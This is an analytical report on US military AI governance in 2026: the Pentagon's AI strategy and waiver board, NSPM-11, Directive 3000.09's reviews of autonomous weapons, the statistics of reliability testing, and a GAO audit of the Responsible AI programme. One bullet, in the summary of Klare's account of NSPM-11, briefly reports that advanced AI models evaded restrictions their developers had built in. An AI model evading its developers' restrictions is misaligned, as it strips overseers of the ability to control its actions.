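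The board's power to waive "non-statutory" requirements is narrower than it sounds, because a secretary can delegate only the authority he has, and he cannot release his department from a president's instructions. When Hegseth created the board, the framework's testing practices still had presidential backing, so the board could not properly have waived them. It could waive the Pentagon's own rules, which include most of the detailed requirements.

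The strategy also redefined "Responsible AI", which had until then meant the programme that carried out the five principles. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth defined it as requiring AI models to be free of ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful and of suppliers' usage policies that limit lawful military applications. He ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, to serve as a main criterion in choosing what to buy. The new definition partly overlaps with the old, since a model that gives distorted answers is unreliable in one sense, but a model could pass every objectivity benchmark and still confuse fuel trucks with missile launchers.

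Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) observed that the strategy did not explicitly withdraw the department's long-standing preference for human control over force, but warned that commanders might interpret the preference differently or ignore it. The warning is plausible, since an officer who has to choose between an old principle and the secretary's latest orders can expect his superiors to give more weight to the orders.

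### NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. Its four policy "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The first two are about getting commercial AI into use quickly. The assurance pillar requires AI to be "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to operate in line with law and policy.

A system can be "designed" to be reliable and still fail constantly, so this duty alone would be weaker than the 2020 principle, which provides for testing and assurance throughout a system's life. A later sentence narrows the gap by calling for "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification to assure, among other things, "appropriate" reliability. These words rank above any departmental memorandum, so the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive them, but it may not need to. If the board drops one test from a Pentagon manual, the department can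 maintain that the remaining tests are rigorous and the resulting reliability appropriate, and NSPM-11 contains no standard for contradicting it.

Follow-up documents were to supply the detail. Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and set the same deadline for a government-wide policy on AI in national security systems and for a classified annex. Standard test methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risks were due a month later. The White House was to review the test methods before publication, and agencies were to publish them only "where appropriate". Outsiders may therefore never be able to compare the methods with what agencies do.

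Commentators disagreed about what the memorandum meant. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented it as a way to give American forces the most advanced and reliable AI "while ensuring their responsible use". In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco welcomed the updates to military AI policy on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

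Michael Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, saw a return to caution. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, treated the passage on rigorous testing as a departure from the administration's earlier guidance. He linked NSPM-11 to an executive order of 2 June that set up a voluntary government review of the most advanced models before their release. In his account, several events had changed the administration's mind:

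- Advanced models had evaded restrictions that their developers had programmed into them.
- Claude Mythos, a model made by the company Anthropic, had proved very good at finding flaws in computer code, which hackers could exploit.
- The Pentagon had quarrelled with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models.

EPIC, a privacy organisation in Washington, pointed out in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25, whose framework listed forbidden uses and minimum safeguards, and does not replace that list. EPIC criticised the new memorandum for paying "lip service" to constitutional rights while telling agencies little about how to protect them. It also objected that the memorandum refers to the privacy of American citizens, although constitutional protections cover many noncitizens too.

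Much of this disagreement comes from comparing NSPM-11 with different earlier policies. Klare compared it with Trump's own 2025 policy, which treated regulation mainly as an obstacle in a race with China, so a presidential demand for rigorous testing looks like a step towards caution. EPIC compared it with the rules of October 2024, which included nine prohibitions and a long list of required practices that no longer apply to agencies. NSPM-11 does forbid agencies to develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. But the White House no longer requires testing as a condition of using AI to estimate civilian casualties, and it has dropped its explicit ban on removing the human from nuclear decisions, though other policies may still impose such requirements.

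EPIC has the stronger case on the text. The testing sentence that Klare found new is less specific than the one it replaced, which directed agencies not to use a system that had failed to prove itself in realistic tests. Another of his examples, the power to end contracts with uncooperative companies, restrains suppliers and gives the government more freedom. Klare is more persuasive about the direction of policy, because an administration that had spent more than a year attacking AI rules chose to write some. EPIC published its criticism four days after the signing, before the government-wide policy came out. That policy could have restored much of what the framework contained, although nothing in NSPM-11 required it to forbid any particular use.

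The two readings barely address the pace of development, but NSPM-11's policy section begins with a promise to "accelerate the development and use of AI" for national security.

### Whether anyone rescinded the 2020 principles

None of these documents rescinds the five principles. Hegseth's strategy does not mention them. NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", but the principles are hard to read as guidance associated with NSM-25, because the Pentagon had adopted them on its own authority more than four years before NSM-25 was issued. The web page on which the Department of Defense announced them now carries a banner labeling it part of a "historical collection" and noting that some of the information may be outdated, but the banner does not repeal the principles. In 2026, GAO, the congressional auditor, was still asking Pentagon project officials how far they had followed the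 tenets for carrying out the principles.

The principles appear to remain formally in force, but they bind officials only weakly. Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring "all existing AI policy guidance" into line with his strategy, and NSPM-11 requires a similar revision to match its own policy. Officials could rewrite everything that gives the principles practical effect without changing the five sentences that state them. A secretary could also withdraw the principles with a one-line memorandum and would not have to publish it.

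The principles have survived partly because they are easy to satisfy. The strategy does not forbid testing, and even brief testing counts as testing. Pentagon leaders would have had a reason to repeal a rule that stopped them from fielding something they badly wanted.

### What Congress has enacted and what it is considering

Congress could end this uncertainty by writing the principles into law, but it has not done so. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* instead requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of issuing any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, though the secretary may add a classified annex. The section also requires the Pentagon to cover legal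 reviews in its reports on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons.

Only Congress can repeal this duty, which makes it harder to remove than anything else in the history of the principles. It also applies to "any successor directive," so rewriting Directive 3000.09, as NSPM-11 instructs, would not end it. But the law does not stop the secretary from issuing a waiver, and lawmakers may not hear of one until a month after it takes effect. The duty covers only the directive on autonomous weapons, so waiving the testing rules for a system that only recommends targets would not normally trigger it. The law also refers to waivers "under" the directive, so a lawyer could argue that it does not apply when the Barrier Removal Board uses its own authority to set the directive aside.

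The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would make the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons a statutory requirement and specify criteria for testing. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to maintain a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning the latter in a separate bill.

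The rules largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft. If Congress enacted the rules, the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive the review, and a future secretary could not abolish it by memorandum.

None of this was law in early December 2026. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that the committee had approved its own version on 4 June. The text introduced in December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill. Outside groups had meanwhile kept pressing for limits. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress called for the act to include "robust guardrails" on safety, ethics and legal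 obligations.

Even the Senate committee's draft largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and military AI. It would make the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

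## The approval process for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, turns general promises about testing and human judgment into a procedure that lets named officials refuse a weapon. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version on 21 November 2012, before the AI principles were written. The Federation of American Scientists reported that its purpose was to reduce the likelihood and effects of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which are attacks on people or things that the commander did not mean to attack.

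Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* cited a decade of changes in the world and the department's rule that it must reissue directives periodically. The new text gave the 2020 principles more force, although Breaking Defense carried a description of it as "not a major policy change". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) reproduces all five principles and, for weapons that need senior approval, includes consistency with them among the things officials must verify.

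### No ban on autonomous weapons

The directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets or require a human to approve every shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that, "contrary to a number of news reports", American policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. Senior officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do, which is the reasoning of a capability race.

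The Pentagon has added to the confusion. In June 2026 an official told reporters that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. "In the loop" normally means a person selects each target or group of targets, and the directive contains no such rule. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, was more accurate at a symposium his office organised in 2024. He asked whether there would always be a human in the loop for every autonomous decision and answered, "I don't think that's possible anymore," The Washington Times (2024) reported.

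The directive instead requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who sends a weapon into an area for half an hour, knowing how it picks targets and what else is there, may have exercised appropriate judgment even if nobody sees the target before the weapon strikes.

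### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive covers weapons from design to use, whether or not they are lethal. It leaves out cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, and munitions that are unguided or that an operator steers by hand. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, said that other policies already governed cyber systems, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported.

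The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ..." A semi-autonomous system attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not all tanks of a certain model.

The distinction depends on who picks the target and has little to do with how advanced the software is. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that the usual definition includes mundane systems that have existed for decades. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticizes the Pentagon's definitions because some weapons fit more than one category, depending on their operating mode. The directive addresses part of this problem by treating a weapon with both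 modes as autonomous.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review, although they still need testing and ordinary approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment rather than people;
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same two provisos;
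- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as some electronic jammers do.

The first exemption explicitly covers semi-autonomous weapons, although the Congressional Research Service's primer can give the impression that they need senior review too. The second probably covers most uses of the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun in use since the 1980s that fires at incoming missiles faster than any human could. With these exemptions, senior review applies mainly to weapons used to attack and weapons that select people as targets.

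### The two reviews

Three senior officials must approve a weapon outside the exemptions before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. Two of the officials take part in both decisions. Any official whose approval is required can block the weapon by refusing.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
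| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations with the real controls, training and doctrine show that it is possible |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon will keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate item, but the general testing rules cover it |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor changes in conditions, data and use |
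| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability in realistic conditions | Tests have assessed reliability, and engineers have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Deployment and use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the legal review |

The testing rules also apply to exempt weapons. Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. They must also test later changes. For example, an update that lets a weapon go back from attacking to searching when it loses its target changes how the weapon moves between operating states, and may require the department to test the whole system again.

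The directive sets no numerical threshold for reliability. It requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" and the risk of unintended engagements to fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Its definition of failure adds that an acceptable level is not the lowest possible risk, since a weapon that never fires would achieve that. The directive assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds, so the approving officials have considerable room to decide what is acceptable.

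### A loitering munition from proposal to fielding

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead and circles until it finds a target. This one uses the vehicle finder from earlier sections. An operator assigns it ten square kilometres of desert for thirty minutes, and it attacks any armoured vehicle of a certain model that it finds there.

The Army first has to classify the munition. It is autonomous because a model of vehicle is not a specific target group, and no exemption applies because it attacks rather than defends. But if the Army removed the other mode and had the operator designate a particular column of vehicles before every launch, nearly the same drone and software would be semi-autonomous. It would then skip both reviews, which gives an office in a hurry a reason to prefer that design.

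It is not always clear which weapons need senior approval. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. Tan thinks it is unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one, and whether anyone could hold the commander responsible if an attack then broke the law. The Pentagon set up a working group with the 2023 directive that can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only if a military service asks.

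If the Army keeps the autonomous design, it can still do a good deal of work before senior officials have to approve it. Formal development begins only after engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design. By then, the software company may have trained its model and the Army may have flown prototypes, because experiments do not count as fielding.

At the first review, officials could reject the munition if it had no means of breaking off at the edge of its area, or if the Army had no plan to test it against decoys. The Army could then correct the design and apply again. Once the munition was approved for development, testing might take months. If it sometimes dived at civilian lorries, the Army could retrain the software, restrict the munition to places without civilian traffic, or argue that the error rate was acceptable. At the second review, officials could refuse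 approval if they disagreed with that argument, or if operators could not tell from their screens whether the munition was still searching.

Any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them because of "urgent military need". The directive does not define that phrase or set a time limit, and a capability race tends to make many needs look urgent, for example when war seems near and a rival appears to have a similar weapon. This waiver does not cover the testing rules, which are in another part of the directive, but the Barrier Removal Board might be able to waive those separately. Emil Michael oversees that board and, as under secretary for research and engineering, is also one of the three officials who must approve a weapon before formal development.

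Approval covers the munition only roughly as the officials reviewed it. To use it over snow, add fuel trucks to its targets or replace its algorithm, the Army would need new reviews at both stages if the change was "substantial". A small monthly update would need tests but probably not new approval. After a year of these updates, the software might differ greatly from the version the officials approved, and the directive does not make clear when the changes add up to a new weapon.

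### What is public about approvals and refusals

No public figures show how many weapons the officials have reviewed, approved or refused, or how many waivers the deputy secretary has granted. Senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Tan infers from the directive that the military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapons, and knows of no report to the contrary. But the directive permits any weapon that passes the reviews, so it does not show whether any have been authorised. Tan also notes that the Pentagon has never directly denied deploying such weapons, and that projects such as Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce them.

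Congress should know more than the public, because the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 requires an annual report to it on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and a later act added a requirement to notify it of waivers. Neither requirement obliges the Pentagon to inform the public. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* criticises the "minimal transparency" about military AI generally, including which systems the Pentagon is adopting and whether they are safe.

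This makes it hard to judge whether the process restrains anything. The lack of known refusals might mean that officials approve whatever they receive, but it might equally mean that the services drop weak proposals early or design their weapons to fit an exemption. The procedure clearly could delay a weapon, but it is not publicly known whether it ever has.

### Whether targeting software is a weapon

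The directive covers only weapon systems, so it may not cover the software that militaries use to find and recommend targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that this boundary is now in the wrong place. The Pentagon's definition concerns what a system does, but people still apply it mainly to drones and missiles. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike would also "select and engage" targets. Bondar and Mande want the definition to include any such software, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere.

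Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on this policy area at the Pentagon, disagree in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026). They distinguish choosing targets from later using a weapon against them. They argue that AI tools that recommend targets "are not weapon systems" because they belong to the first stage, and people then decide whether to go ahead.

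Their distinction fits the directive's wording, but it does not make the recommendations safer. If targeting software mislabels a school as a barracks and an officer accepts the label, even a thoroughly tested missile will hit the school. During the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS reported that the military's use of AI came under scrutiny afterwards. Although this does not establish that AI chose the school, it shows that a serious error can occur before anyone launches a weapon, at a stage that the directive's reviews do not examine.

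Even under a wider definition, software that only suggests targets and leaves the selection to an operator would resemble a semi-autonomous weapon, so it would need the directive's tests but not the senior reviews. The reviews would apply once the software directed force without waiting for a person, which Bondar and Mande expect soon. They want the United States to experiment with autonomy now, and do not propose the wider definition as a way to slow down. They warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Their account of the competition is slightly inconsistent, since they write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

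Horowitz and Kahn also doubt that the largest AI models are well suited for use inside weapons at present. A weapon needs narrow, predictable software, and a general-purpose language model would greatly increase the testing needed to prove that the weapon works. If they are right, the directive's testing rules give engineers a reason to keep such models out of munitions, but the models can still help choose targets.

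### The new targeting doctrine and the overdue revision

The Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that allows AI a larger role in designating targets, according to a Bloomberg report based on internal documents and relayed by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post from the software company SoftwareSeni, goes further and claims that the doctrine moves people from initiating strikes to supervising strikes that AI initiates, sometimes with only seconds to veto them. This stronger claim needs caution because both accounts are second-hand and the Pentagon has not released the text.

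A change in doctrine could loosen the directive's requirements even if its text stays the same. Before fielding a weapon, officials must verify that its controls, training and doctrine together allow appropriate human judgment. If a brief chance to veto becomes normal in doctrine, officials can more easily judge it appropriate.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11) ordered a revision of the directive by early September. After that, the Pentagon is to review it every year to keep up with AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities". The memorandum asks for "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, but does not specify whether the reviews should become stricter or looser.

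Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared that the rules would loosen. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would offset the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgment. According to his office, one of his questions was whether enemies might deliberately cause accidents with autonomous weapons to make allies withdraw American access to their bases and airspace. Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys, although he thought Congress could usefully write the human role into law. Commanders have good reason to avoid weapons that might hit their own troops, but that incentive is weaker where the likely victims are foreign civilians, or where commanders think an unreliable weapon is better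 than none.

The 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline for a revision. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without publishing it. A 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, so they could know of a revision that the public has not seen.

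The Pentagon has moved ahead on spending and organisation without waiting for a new text. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 sought roughly $54 billion for it, according to CSIS. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a separate Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command is due to begin operating by October 2027. If Congress does not pass the legislation that the command needs, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

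## How reliability is tested and how much of the programme was carried out

Neither the Pentagon's reliability principle nor its directive on autonomous weapons states how much testing is enough. Statistical methods can provide a figure, which roughly indicates how much time and staff a promise of reliability requires.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose the Army wants the vehicle finder to make mistakes on fewer than 1% of images. Testers show it images for which they already know the right answer, and it gets every one right. If its true failure rate is p, its chance of passing a single test is 1 − p, and its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly accept no more than a 5% chance of passing a system whose failure rate is p or worse. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

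n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a failure rate of 1% the answer is just over 298, so the finder must pass 299 tests without a mistake. For 0.1% it must pass 2,995. The result is always close to 3 divided by p, so showing that a system is ten times more reliable takes about ten times as many tests.

After 299 tests without a failure, the testers can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This means that a finder with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass such a trial at most one time in 20, not that there is a 95% chance that the finder is good enough. The protection is lost if a team can keep repeating the trial. A finder that fails on exactly 1% of images has a better than even chance of passing at least one of 14 trials, even if nobody improves it between them.

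A good system can also fail the test by chance. A finder that fails on one image in a thousand is ten times better than the Army requires, yet it has about a one in four chance of making at least one mistake in 299 images. Testers can plan for this by allowing failures, but they then need 473 tests to allow one failure and 628 to allow two. An office with a fixed deadline may not have time for a longer trial.

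The Army also has to decide what counts as a failure. Missing a tank is a different mistake from marking an ambulance as a tank, and the overall error rate can be low even if the finder often mislabels ambulances. To show that it mislabels fewer than one ambulance in a thousand, testers need 2,995 images of ambulances, which are much harder to collect than images of empty desert. The required failure rate should also depend on how many images the finder processes. If analysts run 10,000 images a day through it, a 1% failure rate produces about 100 mistakes a day.

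### When old test results stop counting

The formula holds only if the tests are independent and come from the conditions of real use. Three hundred frames from one drone flight share the same light, dust, camera and vehicles. Software that finds the vehicles in the first frame will probably find them in the rest, so the whole set may count as only a handful of independent tests. The conditions of real use are even harder to sample, because an enemy will put out decoys and cover vehicles with netting once it knows what the software looks for. Testers cannot randomly sample the conditions of a future war. They can vary the terrain, weather and tactics as widely as possible, but somebody has to judge whether the variety was enough.

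A new version of the software weakens the old evidence because the tests measured a different system. Retraining a model on new images can make it better at finding trucks in fog and worse at something it used to do well. Strictly, testers can't infer the new version's failure rate from 2,995 tests of the old one without a failure. Those results are still useful, since two versions that give the same answers on a large set of images probably have similar weaknesses. This reasoning relies on the versions being similar, so it is much weaker when a supplier replaces the entire model. A new use, such as taking the finder from desert to snow, also weakens the evidence, even if the software stays the same, because the old tests sampled different conditions.

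The January 2026 strategy makes new versions routine by setting a 30-day target for fielding the latest models. The Department of War also made the target "a primary procurement criterion" for future models, so a supplier that needs longer may lose the sale. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasted the target with the 18 months Microsoft took to bring OpenAI's GPT-4 to the government's top-secret cloud. Testing was probably not the main cause of that delay, since the cloud had no connection to outside networks.

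A thirty-day deadline can leave plenty of time for tests that a computer can repeat on demand, but far too little for tests that need soldiers, terrain and an opponent who adapts. A computer can run 2,995 images in an afternoon if somebody has already collected and labelled them. Running as many field trials with real vehicles would mean averaging about 100 a day for a month, for one use in one set of conditions. For a general-purpose chatbot, testers do not even have a settled list of tasks to sample from.

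The strategy relies on learning from use. Hegseth called for "continuous field experimentation", with feedback from operators "within days not years". This has a statistical advantage, because actual use provides many cases under the right conditions. But somebody has to notice and record the errors, and an analyst who accepts a wrong label may never learn that it was wrong. When the software helps choose targets, the failures that provide the evidence can kill people.

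### The 2022 plan

The Pentagon already had a programme that could have organised all this testing. In June 2022 its Responsible AI Working Council, which brings together officials from across the department, completed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. This plan turned the six tenets of the 2021 memorandum into 64 "lines of effort", each with an office in charge.

Several of them dealt directly with reliability. The Department of Defense (2022) assigned the Chief Digital and AI Office to write a framework for testing AI throughout its life, with standards for documenting the results. The office was to work with the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees realistic trials of weapons. The framework was to include guidance on turning the principles into "testable conjectures". For the vehicle finder, "reliable" might become the claim that it misses fewer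 than 1% of armoured vehicles in daytime images of desert. Testers were also to get a toolkit with templates for test plans and a library of performance measures.

The first line of effort was to "fully staff" the Responsible AI office with experts in technology, policy, acquisition, workforce and governance. Each part of the department was to appoint a Responsible AI lead, give users and developers a way to report concerns, and report to the central office at least once a year on its best examples, including how the systems had failed. The working council was to become permanent and adopt a charter.

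Under the plan, GAO reported, the Chief Digital and AI Office would issue guidance and policy, while the armed services and defence agencies, which the Pentagon calls components, would carry it out and find the staff and money themselves. This makes some sense, since the Navy, for example, knows more about its sonar than an office in Washington does. But a component can neglect the work unless someone at the centre is checking.

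The central office, which is responsible for guidance on testing, has moved down the hierarchy. Until August 2025 it reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. It now reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board. That board can waive the testing guidance.

### What the auditors found

GAO published its audit of the programme on 14 October 2026. It had begun the audit two years earlier, after the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a review, and used interviews, documents and a survey of ten components. Records from the Chief Digital and AI Office showed that 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished in April 2026, almost four years after the plan appeared.

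That count gives every line of effort equal weight, although appointing an official is much easier than building a test framework. Officials told GAO that designating the Responsible AI leads was among the first lines of effort completed. At least one of the more substantial tasks also appears to be done, since the plan called for adding the AI principles to the directive on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon did so in 2023.

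Staffing was worse, with only three of the central office's ten authorised Responsible AI positions filled by February 2026. A 2023 memorandum had authorised the positions, which included an AI ethicist. Officials thought it "unlikely" that they would fill the vacancies or add staff while the office was restructuring, according to passages of the audit quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) noted that officials also believed the department's count of 378 uses of AI was too low. Three specialists would have had trouble keeping track of all these uses, though they were never supposed to test them all.

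The working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials attributed the gap to competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and a contribution to government-wide guidance on AI risk. This work arguably also promoted safe AI. But officials from four components said they had run into problems during the gap that discussion with others would have helped to solve. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and had difficulty learning what other components were doing.

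The council has met again since August 2025, but when GAO reported, it still lacked the charter that the 2022 plan had called for. It therefore had no fixed duties or required meeting schedule, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

### How ten projects followed the guidance

GAO also asked each of the ten components about one AI project. The components were the Pentagon's five armed services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. Their projects ranged from automatic target recognition to agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks with some independence. The components answered between June and August 2025, and GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026. The table gives the results that EconoTimes reported.

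| Practice in the selected project | Components out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Had taken at least one step towards oversight and accountability | 10 |
| Had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in guidance | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| Expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | 7 |
| Had identified operational risks | 6 |
| Said that none of the project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

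The components did best on creating committees and worse on the practices that would reveal an unreliable system. All but three expected continuous monitoring, and those three said they did not know whether it would happen. Their uncertainty is serious because the 2020 principle covers a system's whole life and a new version can invalidate old test results. The four components whose projects had no requirements matching the tenets may still have tested their systems well for ordinary engineering reasons, but a project's requirements determine what its contractor builds more directly than any other document does.

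Some obstacles were practical. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified networks, where much of the riskiest work takes place. The Air Force said that companies disclosed too little about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. Without that information, testers can still count a model's mistakes, but they have a harder time working out why it made them or whether an update has changed something important.

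GAO cautioned that the ten projects it examined do not represent the department as a whole. Each component reported on its own work, and none gave an error rate. Most of their answers date from the summer of 2025, so they are little evidence of what happened after Hegseth told the department to speed up.

The Pentagon said in an email that it agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing needs of the Responsible AI division. GAO set no completion date, and both recommendations were still open in late October. The department has not fully carried out related advice from an earlier audit, in which GAO asked for a timetable for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The Pentagon partially agreed and planned to label the relevant jobs in its personnel system by September 2026, but said it needed more money to do everything GAO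 recommended. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to act on that earlier advice.

### Cuts to the operational test office

The Responsible AI division mostly advises. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has a stronger position because Congress created it by statute in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in testing or in combat. The services run their own trials. The office approves test plans for major programmes, watches the trials and reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether the weapons work. Federal law generally bars a major weapon programme from full production until it has completed operational testing.

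On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the office. Published figures for the cut differ because they count different things. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, but Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that only 106 of the 126 were filled. A defence official gave a lower count at the time, 82 civilians and 12 military staff, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. Staffing later recovered to 45 positions, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). On any of these counts, the office lost about half its staff or more.

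Hegseth justified the order by saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), a group of lawmakers told him that the department had still provided no analysis to support the decision.

The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four. Some of the drop occurred because programmes had finished testing, merged with others or ended, not because of the cuts. Even so, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reported that the remaining staff said they had taken on more programmes than before, sometimes in fields they did not know. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months after the order ended a support contract.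 They thought these changes made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. GAO did not identify a case of this.

Oversight is especially limited for fast-track programmes. A route called the middle tier of acquisition lets the Pentagon prototype and field equipment with fewer of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to look at more of them. Staff worried that the services might choose the route to avoid operational tests.

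Most of this concerns weapons of every kind rather than AI in particular. But under the 2022 plan, this office was to help write the AI test framework, and the plan listed it among the oversight bodies that needed enough expert staff. The reorganisation abolished the directorate for emerging technologies and another for networks, space and missile defence. It also created new units for cyber and space, which grew faster than most of the office.

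Outsiders also have less information now, because by the end of July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. The lawmakers asked Hegseth to restore them, but on 31 August Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon had stopped publishing them.

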